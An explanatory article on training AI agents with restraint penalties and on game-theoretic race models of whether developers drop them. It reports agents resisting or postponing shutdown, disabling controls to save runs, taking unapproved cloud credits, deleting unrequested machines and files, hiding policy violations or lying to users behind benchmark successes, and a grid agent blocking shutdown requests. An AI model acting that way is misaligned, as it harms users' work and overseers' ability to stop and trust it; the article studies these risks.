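# Racing models and the dropping of safety penalties in AI agent training

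## The penalties and the decision to keep or drop them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, and using the results to choose its next step. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule called the reward rates each attempt, and training makes the higher-rated behaviour more likely. A developer can add restraint penalties to the reward, which lower the agent's score for causing side effects, using resources or resisting interruption. These penalties are meant to make agents safer, but they may also make them less capable, so a developer facing competition may gain by leaving them out. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has models of technology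 races that bear on this decision. Those models concern safety precautions in general, so applying them to a single training penalty extends them beyond their original scope.

### How training scores a long task

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. An attempt may take a hundred commands, after which a test suite scores it 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes how most current agent training uses such scores. The training program samples a group of attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets +0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. If one of the passing attempts also wipes a directory unrelated to the bug, it still gets +0.5, and training reinforces everything the agent did in that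 attempt, including the deletion.

A reward based only on the outcome doesn't reflect how the agent achieved it, and breaking rules often helps. Li and Shi consider an agent that makes phone calls for someone and can resolve an issue faster by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's authentication step. In their simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Penalizing each forbidden action, together with some credit for the permitted alternative and demonstrations of it, brought violations close to zero while success stayed high.

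A reward with all three restraint penalties looks like this:

reward = task reward − *a* × impact − *b* × resources used − *c* × resistance to interruption

The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The full sum is a simplification that shows the three penalties together, and published rewards tend to include only some of its terms. *LCO* (2026) models an agent's decision at each step as a task reward minus a term for side effects, while *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) adds four weighted terms, including one for using tools sparingly.

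Whether a penalty discourages an action depends on the size of its weight. If wiping the directory counts as one unit of impact and *a* is 0.6, the destructive attempt scores 0.4 and the group average falls to 0.425. The attempt is then just below average, so training slightly discourages it. If *a* is 0.3, the same attempt scores 0.7 against an average of about 0.46, so training still reinforces the deletion, though less than it would without the penalty.

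### The three penalties and the danger behind them

An **impact penalty** lowers the score for changes to the world that the task did not require. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the standard coding example, in which a user asks the agent to clean a folder and the agent runs a command that permanently deletes work the user wanted. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to take destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. A bonus for leaving edits alone works like a penalty for reverting them, because training subtracts the group's average score from each score, which cancels any constant added to all of them.

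Defining impact is harder than penalising it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known attempts to define it: relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a simpler scheme for an office assistant, labelling each tool by its effect. Sending an email counts as destructive under this scheme, because nobody can make the recipients unread it, although the only change in the mailbox is one extra item.

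A **budget penalty** lowers an agent's reward for using compute, money, time or permissions. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give an agent an allowance of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tool calls or steps, and tell it at every turn how much remains. One of the rewards they compare gives −1 to any attempt that exceeds the allowance, even if it solved the task. Another deducts reward for every unit used, starting with the first action. Under the first rule, a coding agent with 20 tool calls that fixes the bug on its 21st scores lower than one that gives up at 19. These penalties are meant to save resources, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them on tokens. That reason is weaker for permissions, which cost the developer nothing to grant.

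**Interruption rehearsal** means training episodes in which someone pauses or stops the agent partway, and the agent loses reward for resisting or avoiding it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that shows what such an episode could look like, though it was not used for training. The test inserts a stop request into the record of a half-finished coding task. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature proving that the request came from its authorised operator. A rehearsal would penalise the agent for postponing, refusing or simply working on. Across 63,000 such tests on seven models, non-compliance ranged from 0.8% on one coding benchmark to 3.6% on another, and peaked at 11.7% for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. When the model Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply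 the fix before running out of budget".

That reply is a small example of the danger that the last two penalties address. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to pursue them whatever their task. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes through a formal version of the argument, in which an agent that shuts down can't reach any other state, so only a rather particular reward function makes it choose shutdown. Budget penalties are meant to discourage agents from gathering resources, and interruption rehearsal is meant to discourage them from protecting themselves. Impact penalties cover damage an agent does while pursuing its goal, whatever the motive.

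In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for this behaviour in ordinary office and engineering work. Agents could, for example, avert a budget shortfall by taking another team's cloud credits without approval, or save a training run by disabling the controls about to end it. Across ten models, agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The tasks were low-stakes by design, so the results show that the tendency exists in current models but not how it grows with capability.

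### What dropping a penalty means in practice

The simplest way to drop a penalty is to set its weight to zero, which means changing one number. Researchers do this routinely to get a baseline.

A developer can also lower the weight without announcing it, as in the step from 0.6 to 0.3 above. The penalty is then still in the reward but no longer makes training discourage the behaviour. Some reductions are legitimate. *One Policy, Any Budget* automatically reduces the weight on tool costs for questions the agent mostly gets wrong, so that the agent learns to answer them before it learns to limit those costs. Li and Shi fade out their penalties once the agent reliably complies. An outsider who learned only that a penalty had been lowered could not tell whether the developer had a sound engineering reason or had given up on the penalty.

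Leaving out the rehearsal episodes doesn't change the formula. But if nobody interrupts the agent during training, the resistance term is zero in every attempt, so the agent learns nothing from it, however high the weight *c* is.

Developers can also move a restraint from a model's prompts into its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had deployed earlier models with extra prompts warning against overwriting users' data. To improve autonomy, it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data and left out the extra prompts. The flagship version scored slightly below its predecessor on avoidance alone and the same on finishing the task without overwriting. This change does not count as dropping a penalty, though someone who saw only the prompts might think it does.

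Dropping safety penalties can help a competitor partly because of how agents are scored. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that most public leaderboards for agents still rank systems by a single outcome score, such as the percentage of software issues resolved. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined three models' results on a customer-service benchmark and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the user. On a leaderboard that scores only outcomes, an agent trained without an impact penalty loses no points for the damage it does and gains wherever the destructive route is quicker. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes the same incentive for agents to bypass safety constraints.

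Dropping a budget penalty brings a more direct gain. Agents solve harder tasks when they think longer and take more actions, as Lamb and colleagues note, so a score that ignores how much thinking and action an agent uses favours agents that use more. Dropping the penalty can also speed up training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can discourage exploration and leave an agent that avoids tools instead of learning when they help. Rehearsal episodes use compute, and an agent that stops when told to gets no practice in finishing the task. The rehearsals also don't raise the agent's score on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks, because the benchmark doesn't test stopping.

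A penalty's capability cost, written κ (kappa), is the competitive performance a developer gives up by keeping the penalty. κ can be zero or negative. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two training runs that differed only in whether the agent received a small penalty. The agent with the penalty explored more widely and then succeeded more often. Measurements elsewhere vary considerably. If κ is zero or negative, the developer has no competitive reason to drop the penalty, and the problem discussed in the rest of this analysis does not arise.

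### Two developers and one choice

The keep-or-drop game is a small model of this decision, with numbers invented for illustration. Developers A and B sell similar agents in a market worth 10 units, and each must keep or drop one restraint penalty without seeing the other's choice. If both do the same, they get 5 units each. If only one drops the penalty, its agent performs better, so it takes 8 units and the other gets 2. Each dropped penalty also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt everybody, which lowers each developer's expected payoff by 2 units, no matter which of them dropped it.

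| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A drops** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by dropping its penalty whether B keeps its own (6 against 5) or drops it (1 against 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both drop their penalties and each gets 1, though each would have got 5 if both had kept them. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off by making it than if neither had.

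This can happen even if both developers understand the danger and neither is reckless. By dropping its penalties, A gains 3 units of market and takes on 2 units of expected harm. B bears another 2 units of harm, which A does not count. If the expected harm to each developer were 4 instead of 2, it would outweigh the gain, and both would keep their penalties out of self-interest alone. A race over safety can therefore produce a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it does depends on the sizes of the market gain and the expected harm.

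The decision also depends on who bears the harm. The accident in the table is a shared harm, meaning it falls on everyone. The extreme case is existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, in which intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early or permanently loses most of what it could have become. Private harm falls on the developer or its customers. Suppose dropping the penalty also loses the developer 2 units in refunds and departing clients. Dropping it then gains the developer 3 units of market but loses it 4 in total, so keeping the penalty is the better choice whatever the rival does.

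Recent coding agents provide examples of private harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes an internal case in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, substituted three others without asking and killed the processes running on them, possibly destroying unsaved work. After release, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded press reports of the same kind of loss among customers. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. A company has a strong reason to fix a fault that its customers notice. By the logic of the table, it has much less reason to fund interruption rehearsal, which would mainly help prevent a disaster that has not happened and would mostly harm other people.

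### Whether the penalties lower the risk

Every result about such races assumes that keeping the penalty makes a disaster less likely. The disaster probability, *p*, is the increase in the chance that the winning developer's system causes a disaster if the developer dropped the penalty instead of keeping it. If *p* is zero, a race that leads developers to drop the penalty does no shared harm, and a rule requiring them to keep it would have no benefit.

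There are serious reasons to doubt that such penalties work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) considers an agent in a simple grid. The agent must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If the developer penalises it for refusing the request, its best policy is to detour to a button that blocks requests from arriving. If the developer rewards it for accepting, it loops back to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made. The developer can also penalise use of the button, but only after thinking of it, and a real system has more workarounds than anyone can list.

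What an agent learns in training may also fail to carry over to new settings. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models by example to ask before any destructive action, and found that the models tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it with unfamiliar ones. An agent that stops readily can also be tricked into stopping. Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted fake stop requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the more compliant models with genuine requests, obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. Rehearsal that taught an agent to stop for anyone would let saboteurs stop it too.

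Thorstad doubts the danger itself. He argues that instrumental convergence supports fears of catastrophe only with strong further assumptions about what agents value, since a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. He also considers the best-known experiment on the subject, in which three leading models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next step would shut them down. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them more clearly how to comply. If Thorstad is right, *p* may be small for reasons unrelated to penalties.

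The evidence on the other side is solid but concerns modest harms. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of real shell commands, Li and Shi's penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode in a small model that rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty. This is good reason to think penalties can keep agents from deleting files they shouldn't. It doesn't show whether penalties would restrain a far more capable agent with something to gain from evading them, and no experiment has yet measured *p*.

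## The racing-to-the-precipice model applied to a penalty

The keep-or-drop game has two identical developers and fixed payoffs, so it can't show how the danger changes when more developers enter, when one is well ahead, or when they know how strong their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small model that covers all three. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, with "safety" standing for precautions of every kind. Applying it to a single restraint penalty that reduces capability by κ goes beyond the paper.

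### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* developers compete to finish first. Chance gives each of them a capability, *c*, somewhere between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. The number µ is the capability spread. Each developer then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and pays for it one for one in the race:

score = *c* − *s*

The developer with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins and deploys its system. The system works with probability *s*, the winner's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one developer has a capability of 1.2 and chooses safety of 0.8, while another has 0.9 and chooses 0.3. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the less capable developer wins, and the chance of a disaster is 70%.

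A developer's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if any system causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues write as *e*. At η = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the developer as a disaster.

The spread determines how much a developer can gain by reducing safety. When µ is small, the developers are about equally able and one can overtake the others by being slightly less safe, but when µ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race whatever the developers do about safety. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium and suggest that developers might reach it step by step, with each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others until nobody gains from reducing it further.

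### What the developers know

The equilibrium depends on what developers know about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues work through three cases.

With **no information**, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. Since all the developers are in the same position, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

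Now let one developer lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth *s*η, because the system works with probability *s* and success then pays 1 instead of 1 − η. The gain is therefore ε × *s*η/µ. Against that, the developer had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now ε more likely to fail, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

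*s*η/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(η*n*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so once µ reaches η*n*, every developer takes full precautions. Below that point, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(η*n*).

With **private information**, each developer knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balancing of gain against loss gives *s*η(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

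*s*(*x*) = *x*/(η*n* − η + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Strong developers can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones gamble. The most capable developer always wins, so the overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* for the best of *n* random draws:

- if µ is below η*n* − η + 1, risk = 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(η*n* − η + 1)]
- otherwise, risk = (η*n* − η + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ]

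With **public information**, everybody knows everybody's capability, and only the top two developers matter. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − η)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/η. The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, and any more would invite the runner-up to overtake. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the risk:

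- if µ is below η, risk = 1 − µ/[η(*n* + 1)]
- otherwise, risk = 1 − µ/[η(*n* + 1)] + (µ − η)ⁿ⁺¹/[η(*n* + 1)µⁿ]

The first formula follows from the average gap between the best two of *n* draws, which is µ/(*n* + 1). The extra term in the second formula corrects for gaps wider than η, where the leader already takes full precautions, so a wider gap can't make it any safer.

### A penalty that costs κ

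To apply this to a restraint penalty, let *s* be the share of the penalty a developer keeps, and suppose that keeping all of it lowers the score by κ units. The score becomes *c* − κ*s*. Assume for now that safety depends only on the penalty, so that dropping it entirely makes a disaster certain (*p* = 1).

Dividing every developer's score by κ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives *c*/κ − *s*. This is the original race, except that capabilities now range from 0 to µ/κ. Every formula above still holds with µ/κ in place of µ, so halving the amount a penalty takes off a developer's score has the same effect on the risk as doubling the capability spread.

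The table gives the risk of disaster for three developers with a spread of 1.5.

| Enmity η | Cost κ | µ/κ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 7% | 22% |

The top row is easy to check. With no information, safety is 1.5/3, or 0.5. With private information, the best of three draws averages three quarters of the spread, or 1.125, and the winner's safety is a third of its capability, or 0.375. With public information, the average gap between the top two is also 0.375, but the risk is slightly higher than with private information because a gap wider than 1 adds no further safety.

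Cutting κ from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk when developers know nothing, but leaves a 40% chance of disaster when they know everything. An engineer who reduced how much a penalty holds a developer back would therefore lower the risk much more in some races than in others. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, while adding developers generally raises it. With five developers instead of three, at η = 1 and κ = 0.5, the risks are 40%, 50% and 54%. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which is that with private information and a wide spread, adding developers lowers the risk because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

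### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In all these examples, the race is safest when no developer knows anything, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A developer that knows nothing has to weigh the average benefit of cutting safety against the average downside. Once it learns something, it can cut safety in just the situations where that helps it, such as when it is weak or a rival is close behind.

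With private information, only weak developers take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every developer is weak. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. In the third row of the table, a developer with private information takes full precautions unless its capability is below 3 on a scale of 10, and all three developers fall below 3 in only 2.7% of races. With public information, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is within 1 of it, which happens in 27.1% of races. As the spread grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private information, but only in proportion to 1/µ with public information.

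At lower enmity the order can reverse, as in the fourth row, where public information is safer than private. A runner-up that knows it is behind and doesn't much mind losing has little reason to cut safety. If it couldn't see the leader's capability, it might keep cutting safety in the hope of winning. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that developers should share their knowledge of capabilities when both spread and enmity are low, and keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy could hinder the trust that agreements need.

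### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the 2013 model the highest score wins with certainty, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. They use a logistic contest, in which a higher score improves the odds without guaranteeing victory:

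chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 50% of the time at *m* = 0, 52% at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the 2013 model.

Decisive races are mostly more dangerous, because cutting safety raises a competitor's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for no information and private information. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided by luck. In their simulations, risk under public information rises steeply with *m*, then falls slightly beyond about *m* = 20.

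Their main correction is that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Competitors compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. In their worked example, with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private below about *m* = 6 and riskier above it. The 2013 formulas put both risks at about 49.5% for the same values, so the difference would fade again in a race with no luck. No information remains at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

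Under public information, the most dangerous case is two equally capable developers who know they are equal, and this case shows why decisiveness matters so much. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, since the slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint is *m*/4. The prize for winning is again *s*η, so the expected gain is *ms*ηε/4. The loss is ε/2, since the developer had an even chance of winning anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = 2/(*m*η), capped at 1. At η = 0.9, safety is 0.11 when *m* = 20, 0.37 when *m* = 6, and complete when *m* = 2. Close rivals therefore become careful quickly as *m* falls and luck plays a larger part. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak developers, who raise their safety more slowly as *m* falls because their chances of winning change less.

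The score a developer loses to the penalty, κ, affects this contest in two ways. Dividing scores by κ changes the spread to µ/κ, as before, and the decisiveness to *m*κ. For the two equal developers, safety becomes 2/(*m*κη), so halving κ at *m* = 6 raises it from 0.37 to 0.74. It is less clear whether a smaller κ makes openness about capabilities more helpful, because lower decisiveness favours public information but a wider spread favours private information, at least in very decisive races. The switch at *m* = 6 therefore can't be carried over to a race with a different κ.

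*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of contest for two countries that must either race or observe a moratorium. This choice is closer to keeping or dropping a penalty. A country that races keeps its safety at 0.85 and gains 0.15 of score over a rival that pauses. If dropping a penalty also gained a developer κ = 0.15 over an equal rival, that developer would win 54% of the time at *m* = 1 and 82% at *m* = 10. The 8-to-2 market split in the keep-or-drop game corresponds to *m*κ of about 1.4, so that game describes a fairly decisive race. At *m* = 1 and κ = 0.15, a developer that dropped its penalty would gain less than half a unit of market for 2 units of expected harm, so both developers would keep their penalties.

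Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles fast. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Sputnik, launched in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate its predictions. In the missile race, a false claim also mattered as much as a lack of information.

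### Where AI companies stand

The leading AI companies are nearly equal, and their relative positions are close to public information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like those in chess, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

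These figures suggest a narrow spread, but they don't determine µ, which also depends on the cost of safety. A penalty that delayed a developer by a week would be small compared with a four-month gap, while a three-month delay would use up most of the gap. The scores don't determine *m* either. A company whose agents win only 53% of votes might still win most of the customers, depending on what the market rewards. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Much agent training now refines known methods, which would suggest a fairly high *m* and therefore a race in which it is dangerous for developers to see that they are close.

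### How well the model fits a penalty

In the 2013 model, each developer chooses its safety level once, can't respond to what the others do, and by that choice settles how dangerous its system will be. Real developers set their penalties again each time they train a model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds, in which developers act safely or unsafely in each round and the chance of disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped precautions. In such a race, a developer that dropped its impact penalty for one model and restored it for the next would add a limited amount of risk.

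Developers can sustain restraint by responding to each other's choices, a possibility the 2013 model leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one example from the paper, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and an "effective hazard" summarises the danger of racing from the point where capabilities and safety are level. If this hazard is below 0.5, lasting joint restraint is impossible in the equilibria the paper studies. If it is above 1, racing at top speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, both outcomes are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. By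 analogy, two developers facing the same κ and the same enmity could settle into either keeping or dropping their penalties.

This also changes the value of information. Firms may see each other's capabilities only after a delay, because the newest models stay inside the company until release. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, a longer delay can cause restraint to break down. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers firms that can stop developing for good and shows that openness has drawbacks too. If firms are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, quicker news of a rival's stop can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Even quicker news makes stopping early worthwhile again. The advice to keep capabilities secret therefore depends heavily on the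 assumption that developers choose only once.

Companies also decide what to reveal, whereas both race models take the state of knowledge as given. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps others prepare, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that warnings would come mostly from laboratories not worth chasing. Over a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time. In that range, subsidizing warnings increases both their number and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up.

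Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own programme giving security specialists access to its models shortly afterwards, but Ding notes that one can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence of a response is clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The same dilemma could arise with penalties. A developer that published what its agent did when trained without a penalty would warn others of the danger but also show them how capable the agent was.

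Information here means information about capability, not about whether a rival kept its penalties. Public scores combine the two. A leaderboard score is something like *c* − κ*s*, capability minus any performance lost to safety, so a rival that moves up may have improved its methods or dropped a penalty. In the 2013 model's public case, each developer knows the others' capabilities and can work out how much safety they will choose, but real developers can't do that from a score alone.

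The assumption that only the winner's safety counts fits a race to a single decisive system better than it fits commercial agents, because several companies run agents at the same time and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model by giving the winner's safety a weight γ (gamma) and the loser's a weight 1 − γ. With no information, safety is then the original amount multiplied by 1 − η(1 − γ), with the maximum of 1 applied afterward. If the two count equally and enmity is 1, safety halves. Each developer still bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The 2013 formulas are therefore likely to understate the pressure to drop penalties for agents already in wide use.

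The model also represents safety as a single quantity that a developer can adjust by any amount, with each unit of safety reducing performance equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive in their own version. They cite earlier work in which states chose more safety when the trade-off with performance was more concave, meaning roughly that the first precautions reduced performance a little and the last ones reduced it a lot. Restraint penalties don't fit this assumption. In the earlier example of the deleted directory, training no longer discouraged the deletion once the weight was halved, so half the penalty gave much less than half the protection. A developer also has several penalties that reduce performance by different amounts, and can drop the one that reduces it most while keeping the rest.

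A single penalty also covers only part of the risk. In the model, going from full safety to none raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 1, whereas dropping one penalty raises it by *p*, which may be small. If two penalties reduce performance equally but one prevents only a tenth as much risk, that one reduces performance ten times as much per unit of safety, so a developer in this race has far more reason to drop it.

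## How large a capability cost a penalty can carry before developers drop it

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, a developer can reduce its safety by any amount. With a single restraint penalty, the choice is often just whether to include it in a training run. The keep-or-drop game describes that choice. If we replace the game's invented market shares with a contest, we can calculate how large a capability cost, κ, a penalty can carry before developers gain by dropping it. The game is an original illustration built from parts of published models, so its thresholds are not published findings.

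### Two equal developers

Developers A and B are now equally capable, so each wins half the time if they choose alike. A developer that drops the penalty alone gains κ in performance and wins with probability

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*κ))

which is the logistic contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a lead of κ. The payoffs are those of the 2013 model (1 for a safe win, 1 − η for a rival's safe win, 0 for a disaster), except that a disaster now follows with probability *p*, and only if the winner dropped its penalty.

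When both keep the penalty, A expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − η), or 1 − η/2. If A drops it alone, A expects *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − η). Keeping is stable as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*p* ≥ (η/2)(1 − e^(−*m*κ))

To see where the formula comes from, suppose η = 0.8, *m* = 6 and κ = 0.05. Dropping the penalty raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 57.44%, so in every 100 races A wins 7.44 that B would otherwise have won. Each is worth an extra 0.8 to A. But A now risks a disaster in all 57.44 of its wins, including the 50 it would have had anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when *p* is 7.44 × 0.8/57.44, or about 10.4%. If *p* is lower, both developers drop the penalty and end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

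The table gives the threshold for three capability costs. Its last column shows how high *p* can be before developers who have both dropped the penalty would want to restore it.

| κ | Chance of winning after dropping alone | Both keeping is stable if *p* is at least | Both dropping is stable if *p* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 57.4% | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| 0.20 | 76.9% | 28.0% | 48.1% |

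Rearranging the formula gives the largest capability cost a penalty can carry before developers drop it. They keep a penalty that prevents a 1% chance of disaster only if κ is below about 0.004, meaning that dropping it would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50% to no more than 50.6%. For a penalty that prevents a 5% chance of disaster, the limit on κ is 0.022, at which dropping the penalty would raise the chance of winning to 53.3%. For a 20% chance of disaster, the limit is 0.116, and the chance of winning would rise to 66.7%.

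These margins are small by industry standards. Suppose a developer level with its rival could drop a penalty and gain a lead like Anthropic's over OpenAI on Arena, enough to win about 53% of votes. If customers split the same way, the developer would gain by dropping the penalty whenever *p* was below about 4.5%.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises in proportion to enmity, because η is the amount a developer gains by winning a race that a rival would otherwise have won safely. An enmity of 0.8 might be realistic for a firm that would go bankrupt whether it lost the race or a disaster happened, but few people would think losing a race is 80% as bad as human extinction. If losing were 8% as bad as the disaster, the threshold at κ = 0.05 would fall from 10.4% to about 1%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for such cases by letting the cost of a disaster exceed the value of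 winning, which is partly why it finds that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest.

Sharing the prize also lowers the threshold. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyse a pledge by developers to give away part of extremely large profits. Suppose the winner must give away half, and a firm regards money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, an enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect on decisions as an enmity of 0.5, which would lower the threshold at κ = 0.05 to 6.5%.

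Decisiveness (*m*) and capability cost (κ) enter the formula only as a product, so halving either lowers the threshold by the same amount. At κ = 0.05, the threshold is 2% when *m* = 1 and 25% when *m* = 20. As *m*κ grows, the threshold levels off at η/2, because a developer that already wins almost every race has little more to gain. So with η = 0.8, if two developers both keep a penalty that prevents a 40% chance of disaster, neither has a reason to drop it, however large its capability cost.

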